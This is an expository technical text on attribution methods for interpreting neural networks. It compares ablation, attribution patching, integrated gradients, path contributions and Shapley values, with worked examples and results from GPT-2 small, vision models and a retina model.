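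The second problem is that direct and indirect effects can cancel. If a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, its total effect is 0.10. A gradient that overstates the indirect part by 11% puts it at −0.999, and the estimate drops to 0.001. AtP\* therefore repeats the calculation once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the results. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.001. AtP\* divides the sum by 11 instead of 12 because the component's own layer contributes nothing, which gives 0.092. The component no longer looks irrelevant, although the estimate is close to 0.10 only by coincidence.

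Kramár and colleagues support this explanation with three components whose ranking the correction greatly improved. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, a clear sign of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

Because the correction averages absolute values, the corrected scores no longer sum to any change in the output. This matters little for AtP\*, which uses the scores to decide which components to patch first and then measures the real effects of the top candidates. It also patches random groups of the remaining components to check for any it missed. AtP\* found important components with fewer runs than the other methods tested, but neither correction deals with redundancy. Another way to avoid flat regions is to average gradients along the whole path from the corrupted to the clean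 activations, as integrated gradients does.

### A linear model fitted to random ablations

A straight line based on one point can be wrong everywhere else, so a fourth approach fits the line to many points. *Component attribution*, as *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) defines it, is the task of predicting how a given output would change under ablation. Its method, COAR, ablates many random subsets of components, records the output each time, and uses regression to find the weights that best fit

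v(S) ≈ b + sum of wᵢ over all i in S

where S is the set of intact components. The weight wᵢ is component i's score. Nothing inside the network stays frozen, so later components, attention and normalisation all react normally. What the researcher fixes instead is the mix of contexts, through the share of components left intact in each sample.

That choice can decide the result. For two components that form an OR gate or an AND gate with an output of 1, and many independent random ablations, the fitted weights are:

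| Chance that each component stays intact | Each weight, OR gate | Each weight, AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The weights are close to the remove-one effects when ablation is light and to the keep-one effects when it is heavy. At 50% ablation, the two gates get identical scores even though OR needs only one input and AND needs both. Only the intercept b differs, at 0.25 for OR and −0.25 for AND. The weights sum to 1 for both gates, but this does not carry over to larger groups. If an output requires three components together, each gets a weight of 0.25 at 50% ablation, so the weights sum to 0.75.

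Unlike the others, this approach can be tested by using the fitted model to predict the results of ablations that were not used to fit it. For the OR gate at 50%, the model predicts 0.25 with neither component intact, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, when the true values are 0, 1 and 1. The correlation between predicted and true values is still 0.82, even though the interaction is as large as the total effect. A high correlation shows that the weights capture much of the variation across random ablations, but the prediction for any particular combination can still be badly wrong.

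*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* reports that COAR works across several architectures, datasets and tasks, and describes five experiments that use its scores to edit a model's behaviour without further training. Editing can be harder than predicting random ablations, because an editor chooses which components to remove. If each head in GPT-2 small had a 10% chance of ablation, all three name-movers would be missing in one sample out of 1,000 on average, and the name-movers and all eight backups in one out of 100 billion. The fit would have practically no data on removing all 11 heads together, which does the most damage relative to the heads' separate effects, and testing the fit on new random samples would not reveal this gap.

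## Dividing an output among all its paths with integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages gradients all the way from the corrupted to the clean values, which avoids the flat regions that make a single gradient misleading. Its scores can also sum exactly to the change in output. The method was developed to score inputs, but the same algebra extends to hidden neurons, connections and individual paths.

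### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients for scoring pixels or words. Let F be the output, x the input and x′ the baseline, such as a black image. The method moves the input along the straight line x′ + α(x − x′) as α goes from 0 to 1. During a small step dα, input i changes by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα, and the output changes by the sum of these changes, each multiplied by its gradient. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the small changes add up to the total:

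F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·(∂F/∂xᵢ) dα

Each input's score is its share of all the steps:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) dα

The scores are therefore complete for any function that has a gradient almost everywhere along the line. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral.

In the last section, single gradients assigned almost no effect to either redundant component of the saturated function. Integrated gradients include the steep rise between the function's flat ends, so they assign each component 0.497, half of the true joint effect.

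Any smooth curve from the baseline to the input, not only the straight line, gives complete scores, but different curves give different scores. For Y = M₁ + M₂ + M₁·M₂, with a total of 3 to divide, switching on one activation before the other gives the first a score of 1 and the second a score of 2, while the straight line gives each 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single curve that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Economists call the straight-line division Aumann–Shapley cost sharing when the amount to be shared is the cost of a project.

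Averaging over several curves can also treat interchangeable inputs equally. The Shapley value does this by averaging over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to final value. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where it disagrees with integrated gradients. The output is the smaller of x₁, which rises from 0 to 1, and x₂, which rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients follows the straight line, along which x₁ is smaller, so x₁ gets the whole score of 1. When the inputs switch one at a time, the output rises only at the second switch. Each input switches second in half of the orders, so the Shapley value gives each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

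### The flow through a hidden neuron

Inputs affect the output through hidden layers, so the chain rule can break their scores down further. If every route from input to output crosses a layer of neurons y₁, …, yₘ, then

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂yⱼ)·(∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, put this sum into the formula for integrated gradients and called the part that runs through one neuron its conductance. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) writes the result as a set of flows, each from one input through one neuron. If the flows are arranged in a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, each row adds up to that input's integrated gradient and each column adds up to that neuron's conductance. The integrated gradients and the conductances therefore sum to the same change in output.

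Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that the sum over inputs is unnecessary:

conductance of y = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)·(dy/dα) dα

At each step, the method multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the output's gradient with respect to that activation. Standard software can do this with little compute.

Conductances within one layer sum to the output change, but adding them across layers counts the same effect repeatedly, as with attribution patching scores. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses each layer's attention heads, so the sum must include the stream as well as the heads to equal the output change.

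Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier, using 100 images and the ten highest-scoring filters for each. (A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image.) The conductances had a correlation of 0.79 with the effects of removing the filters one at a time. A single gradient multiplied by the activation had a higher correlation, 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because removing one filter from an intact network is much like taking a gradient there. Also, scores that sum to the total cannot in general match the effects of removing filters one at a time, because those effects do not usually sum to the total.

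Completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the right total for removing the whole layer, which does not make them good predictors for groups of neurons. Shrikumar and colleagues returned 10% of a layer's neurons to their baseline activations in a network that classifies handwritten digits, then compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation, which is not a complete method. DeepLIFT, an older method that is complete but has different rules for non-linear steps, had an average error of 145.7.

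### Averaged gradients for connections

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied the idea to the connections of a language model. Their method, EAP-IG, is edge attribution patching (EAP) with an averaged gradient:

score(u → r) = (u_clean − u_corrupted)·(average gradient with respect to r's input)

The method averages over m runs of the model on blends of the clean and corrupted token embeddings. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough, so it still takes far less compute than patching each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections.

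They built circuits for six tasks and measured how much of the model's performance each circuit recovered with all other connections corrupted. EAP-IG circuits matched or outperformed EAP circuits. The difference was largest when the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, where EAP needed about 1,000 connections before its circuit recovered anything. On the IOI task, however, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 with logit difference as the measure, while circuits built from actual patching scores passed 0.8.

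Averaging the gradient gave scores that correlated better with the true patching effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, and the top 50 or so connections were more often the right ones. The scores were not consistently closer in size to the true effects. Averaging also lets researchers measure importance by how far the model's predictions move from their original values. Plain EAP can't do this, because that distance has a gradient of zero at the clean input.

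Despite their name, EAP-IG scores do not divide the output among paths, for two reasons. Like conductances, they count the same path more than once when added across layers. They also multiply the whole change in u by an average gradient, whereas conductance multiplies each small change in u by the gradient at that step. These calculations generally give different results because the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages.

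A network with a single path shows the difference. Let the input x rise from 0 to 1, let u = x², and let the output be u². The connection from u to the output carries the entire output change of 1. The gradient of the output with respect to u is 2u = 2x², which averages ⅔ as x rises from 0 to 1. With many steps, EAP-IG multiplies this average by the total change in u, which is 1, and gives the connection a score of ⅔. Pairing each gradient with the change in u at the same step gives ∫₀¹ 2u du = 1.

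### The influence of one path

By the chain rule, the gradient of a multilayer network's output with respect to an input is a sum over all paths between them, where each term is the product of the local derivatives along one path. In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) defined the influence of a path as the average of its product along the line from the baseline to the input. They required the influences of all paths in any natural decomposition to sum to the influence of the input, and observed that the chain rule gives such a decomposition.

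Lu and colleagues studied an LSTM, a type of network that was common before transformers. It reads one word at a time and carries information forward in a memory called the cell state, with gates that control what enters and leaves. After a subject such as "boys" and an intervening noun such as "tree", the model should prefer "run" to "runs". To isolate grammatical number, they used the midpoint between the embeddings of the subject's singular and plural forms as the baseline.

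The same path had the largest positive attribution in every type of sentence. It enters the second layer's memory at the subject and stays there until the verb. In the simplest sentences, which have only 16 paths, it accounted for 47% of all positive attribution with singular subjects and 33% with plural ones. In sentences with more than 41,000 paths, its share was between 3% and 7%, which is still large for a single path.

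Intervening nouns affected the verb through the same kind of path. A noun whose number differed from the subject's pushed the model toward the wrong verb form but didn't weaken the subject's contribution. Lu and colleagues checked this by fixing parts of the model at their average values. In sentences with one intervening noun, the intact model was right 87% of the time. Keeping only the subject's main path reduced accuracy to 70%, and removing only that path reduced it to 51%, about the level of guessing. Removing the intervening noun's path raised accuracy to 93%.

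### Complete Path Contribution

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, turned this quantity into a general accounting system. Let a path p run through neurons A⁰, A¹, …, Aᴸ, from one input to the output. Its contribution is

C(p) = ∫₀¹ (∂Aᴸ/∂Aᴸ⁻¹) × … × (∂A¹/∂A⁰) × (dA⁰/dα) dα

In the earlier residual network f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, with f₀(x) = x and f₁(a) = a², the output rose by 6, but the separate effects of the four paths summed to 4 or 8. With integrated gradients, the derivative of f₁ at x = α is 2 × 2α = 4α, so each of the two paths through f₁ contributes ∫₀¹ 4α dα = 2. The other two paths contribute 1 each, and the sum is 6.

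Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is equivalent to Lu and colleagues' influence paths, and extend it by defining the contribution of any part of a network as the sum of the contributions of all paths through it. This sum is the integrated gradient for an input and the conductance for a neuron. Connections and groups of neurons get scores on the same scale.

The proof that the scores sum at every level is short. Suppose that smaller parts H₁, …, H_K divide the paths of a part H among them, with each path in exactly one of them. The contribution of H is a sum over its paths, and sorting the terms of a sum into groups doesn't change the total, so

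C(H) = C(H₁) + … + C(H_K)

When H is the whole network, its contribution equals the full change in output, by the completeness of integrated gradients. An input's score is therefore exactly the sum of the scores of its outgoing connections, and each connection's score is the sum of the scores of the longer paths that begin with it. Liu and colleagues write that earlier work on influence paths did not state this hierarchical completeness. It follows almost immediately from Lu and colleagues' conservation rule, so the main advance is using it to compare levels.

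#### A network with one product

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a network of two inputs, a and b, and one hidden neuron c:

c = a × b, d = a + b − c

For inputs of 0 or 1, the output d is an ordinary OR, although the paper describes it as approximating an exclusive-or. Each of the two inputs has a direct path to d and another through c, making four paths in total.

With a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero, the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, a and b both equal α. The derivative along either direct path is always 1, so each direct path contributes 1. Along a → c → d, the derivative of c with respect to a is b = α, and the derivative of d with respect to c is −1. This path therefore contributes ∫ −α dα = −½, and by symmetry b → c → d also contributes −½.

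For comparison, Liu and colleagues apply path patching. When each path has its own copy of the input, the function becomes a₁ + b₁ − a₂b₂.

| Path | Remove-one effect | Keep-one effect | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −1 | 0 | −½ |
| b → c → d | −1 | 0 | −½ |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 |

As with M₁·M₂ earlier, the remove-one effects include the product twice and the keep-one effects omit it. The contributions include it once and sum to the true change of 1. Grouping the paths by neuron gives ½ for a, ½ for b and −1 for c.

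Paths can also explain a score of zero. At a = 1 and b = 2, the direct path from a contributes 1 and its path through c contributes −1. The total for a is therefore 0, and seeing only that total would suggest that a has no effect.

#### Agreement with the Shapley value

The contributions in the table are also the Shapley values of the four paths, because the function is multilinear in the copies, meaning that it changes linearly with each copy when the others are fixed. The gradient for one path at the point α therefore equals its average patching effect when each other path is intact with probability α. Averaging this gradient over α from 0 to 1 gives equal weight to each possible number of intact other paths, which yields the Shapley value. For a path through c, the effect is −1 if the other path through c is intact and 0 if not, so the gradient at α is −α and its average is −½.

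Path contributions can differ from Shapley values when the output is non-linear in a single path's input. Suppose that two paths with inputs p and q, which both go from 0 to 1, produce an output of p²q. The output is 1 if both paths are fully on and 0 if either is off, so the Shapley values are ½ and ½. The contribution of p is ∫ 2α·α dα = ⅔, and that of q is ∫ α² dα = ⅓. An output of pq would give the same results in any experiment that sets each path fully on or off, but its contributions would be ½ and ½. Path contributions therefore depend on the network's behavior at intermediate values as well as its response to patching.

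#### Searching for the strongest paths

A network with 784 inputs and 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths, too many to list. For a single gradient, however, some properties of the paths can be computed without listing them. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) shows that other pairs of operations can replace the addition and multiplication in an ordinary gradient calculation, provided that the second operation distributes over the first. For example, using absolute values and replacing addition with the maximum gives the size of the strongest path in one backward pass.

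This shortcut does not work with integrated gradients, because a path's contribution is a sum over many points on the line, and a partial path that is strong at one point can be weak or have the opposite sign at another. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020), which studied an early transformer language model, therefore started from broad sets of paths and narrowed them greedily, without a guarantee of finding the strongest ones.

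Liu and colleagues use a best-first search, which does have this guarantee. It works with prefixes. A prefix is the first part of a path, and it stands for all the paths that begin that way. The search

1. works backwards from the output and finds, for each neuron and each integration step t, the largest absolute product of derivatives on any route from that neuron to the output, R(t);
2. gives every prefix a running value v(t) for each step, which is the change in the input times the derivatives so far, weighted by the size of the step;
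3. assigns the prefix an upper bound of Σₜ |v(t)|·R(t), which the absolute contribution of its completions cannot exceed;
4. repeatedly takes the prefix with the highest bound and extends it by every possible next neuron, using the exact absolute contribution in place of the bound once a path is complete;
5. returns a complete path when it reaches the top of the queue.

For example, a prefix with running values of 0.3 and −0.1 and largest remaining products of 2 and 4 has a bound of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. A completion with remaining products of 2 and 1 would contribute 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The bound is loose because it uses the best route for each step separately and ignores cancellation between steps. No completion can exceed it, though, so a complete path of size 1.1 at the top of the queue is larger than any path with this prefix. Every path not yet returned belongs to exactly one entry in the queue,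 and extending a prefix never raises its bound, so the search returns the paths in order of size, largest first.

The search took 11 minutes on a laptop to find the 100,000 strongest paths in the 12-layer network. The running time grew at most about linearly with the number of paths requested, though Liu and colleagues have no guarantee for the worst case. In a smaller network, searching layer by layer and following only the strongest connections required about 100 times as many candidates to find the same paths, and following the strongest neurons required about 10,000 times as many.

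### Cancellation between paths

An active neuron can have a contribution near zero, either because its onward paths are all weak or because they are strong but cancel out. A score for the neuron cannot distinguish these cases. Liu and colleagues looked for such a neuron in a small classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They picked one in the first layer that was often active and important for the right answer overall, but whose activation correlated little with its contribution.

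On images of the digit 3, this neuron was highly active but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3. It has 128 × 128 = 16,384 onward paths to that logit, each grouping all the neuron's inputs. The positive and negative paths were about as strong as in cases where the neuron had a large net effect, but they nearly cancelled. Liu and colleagues also split the scores of neurons in the next layer by path, and found that some had strong paths that nearly cancelled, while others had only weak paths.

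To see how common this is, they repeated the calculation for all 128 neurons in the first layer and all 100 combinations of image class and output logit. They measured cancellation as the sum of the absolute contributions divided by the absolute value of their total, so a value of 1 means nothing cancels. This ratio was roughly three times as large over a neuron's paths as over its 128 connections to the next layer. Networks trained from three random seeds gave nearly the same distribution.

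A connection's contribution is the sum of its paths, so dividing it into paths can reveal more cancellation but never less. The factor of three is an empirical finding, and it depends on what counts as a node. For example, replacing a neuron that outputs x with two neurons that output 11x and −10x would raise the measured cancellation from 1 to 21 without changing what the network computes.

Liu and colleagues also found that the strongest paths, less than 0.1% of the total, sum to half of the output change, while reaching half takes around 1% of connections or close to 10% of the neurons in a layer. In absolute numbers the order is reversed, because the network has about 1.6 billion paths. 0.1% of them is 1.6 million paths, while 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons. The remaining paths aren't necessarily weak, since large ones with opposite signs can cancel each other.

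#### Attention heads in a vision transformer

The same method works for larger components. Liu and colleagues applied it to ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, with the average training-type image as the baseline. They chose two blocks and grouped paths by which of the 12 heads each path went through in each block, or whether it bypassed the heads through the residual stream. This gives 13 options per block, and so 169 groups.

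Across 50 images of pill bottles, the largest contributions for blocks 3 and 9 came from paths that used a head in one block and the stream in the other. Paths through a head in both blocks contributed less, but they included positive and negative groups that partly cancelled. The main patterns among these head pairs varied in strength from image to image, and some changed sign. For blocks 1 and 10, nearly all the output came from paths that bypassed the heads in both. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know what any of the patterns mean.

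This calculation lets attention vary, so the gradient of a head's output includes the effect of changes in where the head attends. If a head's output is an attention weight times the copied information, and both rise together from 0 to 1, each gets ½ of the credit. The frozen-attention split in the last section gave all the credit to the copied information. However, the scores for head pairs do not separate these two sources.

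#### A model of the retina

The remaining experiments use a network that predicts how the mouse retina responds to films of natural scenes. It has two hidden layers, each with 16 channels that correspond to types of retinal cell. Its outputs are the firing rates of 36 recorded ganglion cells, which send the retina's signals to the brain. Summing over positions leaves 16 × 16 = 256 paths per ganglion cell.

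In all 36 cells, the paths partly cancelled. Their absolute contributions summed to 2.7 to 12.8 times the net output (median 6.2), and inhibitory paths supplied 45% of that sum. In the cell that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, inhibitory paths became active just as the excitatory ones peaked. Liu and colleagues suggest that inhibition sharpens each burst of firing instead of constantly suppressing the cell. A score for each channel would have hidden this, because the same channels carried both kinds of path.

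Path contributions rose and fell together in groups, and four groups accounted for a median of 82% of the variance in those contributions. Cells that fire when light increases tended to share a dominant group, which differed from that of cells that fire when light decreases. These results describe the model, which predicts the recordings only moderately well. Its median correlation with a cell's average response was 0.42, or 0.60 after correction for noise in the recordings. A second model trained from another random seed gave similar results for the main cell.

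### Contributions compared with patching

Liu and colleagues checked path contributions against patching in the digit classifier. They patched each of the 100 strongest paths of the active but ineffective neuron in 3,001 contexts. In one context, all other neurons were intact. In the others, each of the 127 other first-layer neurons had a 10%, 25% or 50% chance of being set to its baseline value. The contributions followed the patching effects closely, and the differences between the two were smaller than the variation in many of the effects across contexts.

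For each of the 100 combinations of class and logit, they also patched all of the neuron's positive paths together, then all its negative ones, then all 16,384. The changes in output nearly matched the sums of the paths' contributions. This is a better result than Shrikumar and colleagues obtained for groups of neurons, though the networks and the groups differ.

The test is mild because none of the contexts patched more than half of the other neurons on average, which is far from the keep-one end, where every other path is patched. The agreement between contributions and remove-one effects also suggests that these paths interact little, in which case most reasonable methods would give similar scores. A harder case is name-mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, whose keep-one effect is about nine times its remove-one effect.

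### CODEC

A related method from the same group, CODEC, works with whole channels. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. For 50,000 images, they computed how much every channel in selected layers of the image classifier ResNet-50 contributed to its top logit. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds data from a few active parts at a time, to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together, which they call modes.

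Modes found from contributions matched image classes better than modes found from activations, especially in the middle layers. They were also more useful for controlling the network. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels with the highest weights in two modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When only those channels were kept, the network could recognise little except black widows.

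A channel's CODEC score is the sum of all paths through it, so CODEC cannot detect paths that cancel within a channel. Melander and colleagues also used only positive contributions to find their modes, so the modes do not divide up the whole output. Removing channels by mode was less effective in a vision transformer than in ResNet-50. For large language models, they examined only how the computation scales.

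### Dependence on the baseline and the line

A path's contribution is its share of the change in output from a particular baseline. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis of the digit neuron with black, grey, white and average images as baselines. The amount of cancellation barely changed, and the lists of strongest paths generally overlapped by more than 80%. On a few images, nearly all the paths reversed sign between two baselines, because the neuron's activation on the image was higher than on one baseline and lower than on the other.

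All four baselines are meant to be neutral, but a language model has no obvious equivalent of a blank image. Researchers normally use a second prompt as the baseline, and the choice of prompt can matter a great deal, as it did for the interactions in the IOI circuit. Two baseline prompts can each give a complete set of scores, but the two sets may not resemble each other.

Integrating along a straight line is another choice. In the network with one product, raising a first and then b would assign 1 and 0 to the two paths from a, and 1 and −1 to the two paths from b. The four contributions still sum to 1. The argument for the straight line is that it treats interchangeable inputs equally, but this does not extend to hidden components, whose activations need not rise in a straight line.

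Suppose one input x rises from 0 to 1 and drives two hidden neurons, u = x and w = x², and the output is u × w. Both neurons go from 0 to 1, and the output depends on them symmetrically. But w contributes ∫ x·2x dx = ⅔ and u only ⅓, because w rises later, when u is already mostly on. If the output were instead the OR function u + w − uw, u would get ⅔ because it rises first. The split between jointly needed or redundant components thus depends partly on which responds earlier to a blended input.

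A backup that stays inactive along the whole line gets a contribution of zero, because its activation never changes. Unlike the Shapley value, path contributions therefore count a dormant backup as not having contributed to the output, and they don't show that it would take over after an ablation.

The blended inputs may also be unnatural. Although a half-dark image is still an image, the midpoint between the embeddings of "John" and "Mary" is not a word, and a model's response to it may reveal little about how the model handles real names. Patching one component at a time has a similar problem because it combines activations that never occur together. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection to the Shapley value, which evaluates many such combinations.

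### The missing test on language models

Liu and colleagues report no experiments on language models, although they cite cancelling heads in GPT-2 small as a reason for studying paths. The obstacle is memory, because their search needs the derivatives between neighbouring layers. They estimate that one matrix of these derivatives for GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes at the level of single neurons. The 12-layer digit network already reached 80 gigabytes on a machine with 36 gigabytes. Computing derivatives only when the search needs them would save memory but take more time. Storing fewer entries in the queue cut its peak size from 3.7 million entries to about 200,000 in one test, but made searches between 1.8 and 12 times slower.

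Treating whole heads as nodes would leave far fewer paths, but it makes the bound harder to compute because a head contains many neurons with different derivatives. Scoring a set of paths that the researcher has already chosen takes much less computation, with one backward pass per integration step regardless of the number of paths. For example, it should be feasible to compute the contribution of the paths from the S-inhibition heads through the name-movers in GPT-2 small, which has the same number of heads per layer as the vision transformer. This test would show how the method divides credit in a circuit where remove-one and keep-one effects are known to disagree.

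## Dividing credit by the Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Shapley proposed in the early 1950s, divides a game's payoff among its players. In a neural network, the players are components, and the payoff is the change in output between the fully ablated network and the intact one. The method switches components fully on or off in every combination, so, unlike integrated gradients, it gives some credit to a dormant backup.

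Imagine starting from the ablated network and switching the components on one at a time in a random order. Each component receives the change in output that its own switch causes, and its Shapley value is the average of this change over all n! orders. Grouping the orders by the set S of components that come before component i gives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The weights give every size of S the same total, 1/n. With two components, the formula is the plain average of the keep-one and remove-one effects. With the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, each of those two effects has a weight of only 1/144, and almost all of the score comes from contexts in which some of the other heads are intact and some are not.

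### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

The usual justification for this formula is that it follows from four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), which is the property called completeness in earlier sections.
- Symmetry: two components get equal scores if adding either one to any set of other components gives the same output.
- Dummy: a component that never changes the output, whatever the context, gets zero.
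- Additivity: if one table is the sum of two others, each component's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

Shapley originally used three axioms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, one of them covered both efficiency and dummies by requiring that if the output depends only on the components in a set T, their scores sum to v(T).

The theorem is that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms for every possible table. Each axiom is needed to rule out some alternative. Remove-one effects satisfy every axiom except efficiency. Switching the components on in one fixed order satisfies every axiom except symmetry. Giving every component an equal share of the total violates only the dummy axiom. Rescaling the remove-one effects so that they sum to the total violates additivity, and the rescaling is undefined when the effects are all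 zero.

The proof starts with simple tables, in which the output is 1 if every component in some set T is intact and 0 otherwise. The components outside T are dummies and get zero. Those inside T are symmetric and their scores must add up to 1, so each gets 1/|T|. Any table is a weighted sum of simple tables (plus a constant) in exactly one way, so additivity fixes the scores for the whole table. The Shapley value therefore always divides an interaction equally among the components that take part in it. The earlier example Y = M₁ + M₂ + M₁·M₂ is a sum of three simple tables, and each activation gets 1 from its own term and ½ from the product, for a total of 1.5.

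Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms need to hold only for tables built by adding and subtracting the subgames of v, not for every conceivable table. A subgame here is the table that results from keeping some of the components permanently ablated, so the argument for one network's scores needs only that network and its damaged versions.

The theorem doesn't show that the axioms suit a neural network, and it takes the table as given. In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) give an example from a model that predicts survival from health data. For one person, the Shapley value of age was 0.10 when absent features were set to fixed background values, and −0.26 when they were set to values typical of someone with the features that were present. Both scores satisfy the axioms, but they come from different tables. The table also depends on whether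 a component is ablated to zero or to its mean, and on whether activations are stored or recomputed.

### Three heads and one output

Suppose the output is 1 if head C and at least one of heads A and B are intact, and 0 otherwise. The three heads can be switched on in six orders. In the four orders where C comes second or third, the output rises when C is switched on. In the order C, A, B it rises when A is switched on, and in the order C, B, A it rises when B is switched on.

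| Head | Keep-one effect | Remove-one effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An engineer who wants to delete one head should use the remove-one effects, which are exact for this purpose. Deleting A or B leaves the output unchanged, and deleting C removes all of it. However, these effects hold only for a single deletion. Once A is gone, B's remove-one effect is 1, so deleting both heads because each scored zero would remove the whole output. The remove-one effects happen to sum to the total here, so a completeness check would not reveal this problem. The keep-one effects are all zero, which shows that no head can produce the output alone. It does not show that a head can safely be deleted, because C's keep-one effect is also zero and the output depends entirely on C.

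The Shapley values show that A and B matter in some context, which neither of the other columns shows. But they don't predict the result of any deletion, since no deletion changes the output by 1/6 or 2/3. A network that added 1/6 from A, 1/6 from B and 2/3 from C would have the same Shapley values, but deleting A and B together would lower its output by 1/3 instead of 1. A nonzero Shapley value is therefore a reason to test combinations before deleting a head. Deleting a head with a value of zero may also be unsafe, because a head that helps in some contexts and hurts in others can average out to zero.

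### Exact values and samples

An exact calculation requires the full table, which doubles in size with each added component. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports running all 1,024 subsets of ten attention heads from the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using mean ablation. This took about 21 minutes on one CPU for five samples of prompts. At that rate, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit would take more than two and a half years.

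With many components, Shapley values have to be estimated by sampling. The researcher draws a random order, ablates the components one after another, records each change in output, and averages each component's changes over many orders. Each order of n components takes n runs after the intact one and yields one sample per component. The changes within an order always sum to the total, so the estimates are complete even after a single order, though they may be very inaccurate. In the three-head example, a single order gives one head a score of 1 and the others 0. Head A's true score is 0.17, and the typical error in its estimate is still about 0.04 after 100 orders.

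It is also possible to get Shapley values from a regression. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, describe a standard method of this kind, KernelSHAP, which samples subsets with the weights

(n − 1) / (number of subsets of size s × s × (n − s))

where s is the number of intact parts. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the fit has to match both exactly. With all subsets included, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. COAR, which fits a linear function to random ablations, thus differs from the Shapley value mainly in how it weights the ablations.

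Eggen and colleagues also reduce the computation by replacing the table. They score input tokens, and in their simplest version v(S) is the sum of one number per token, computed from attention weights and their gradients. This table is additive, so a token's Shapley value is its own number and there is no need to average over orders. They acknowledge that such scores describe the model only as far as the substitute table captures its behaviour.

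### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made sampling practical for Inception-v3, a large image classifier. They scored its 17,216 filters by their contribution to accuracy, and ablated a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images. Two shortcuts each reduced the computation by roughly a factor of ten. First, once accuracy in a partly ablated network fell below a threshold, they counted all later changes in accuracy in that sampled order as zero. Second, they stopped sampling a filter once they were confident whether it belonged among the top 100. In a smaller network, scores from this selective sampling had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling.

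The amount of computation saved by stopping once the network no longer worked suggests that the classifier usually failed after losing about a tenth of its filters. If so, the scores mostly reflect each filter's effect when at least 90% of the filters are intact. The Shapley formula gives every subset size equal weight, but a filter's marginal effect is zero once the network has failed.

Ablating the ten highest-scoring filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Ablating 20 random filters did not change it. Ablating the top 30 reduced accuracy to chance, which took about twice as many filters when they were ranked by conductance, the integrated-gradients score for neurons. For single image classes, Shapley values were also better than remove-one effects at identifying sets of filters whose removal hurts accuracy, as one would expect if some filters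 have substitutes.

Negative Shapley values can also identify filters that reduce accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters of a network that infers gender from photographs of faces, using their effect on accuracy in a test set balanced by gender and race. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. When they chose filters by conductance instead, average accuracy reached 88.7% after they removed 105 filters, many more than they removed using Shapley values.

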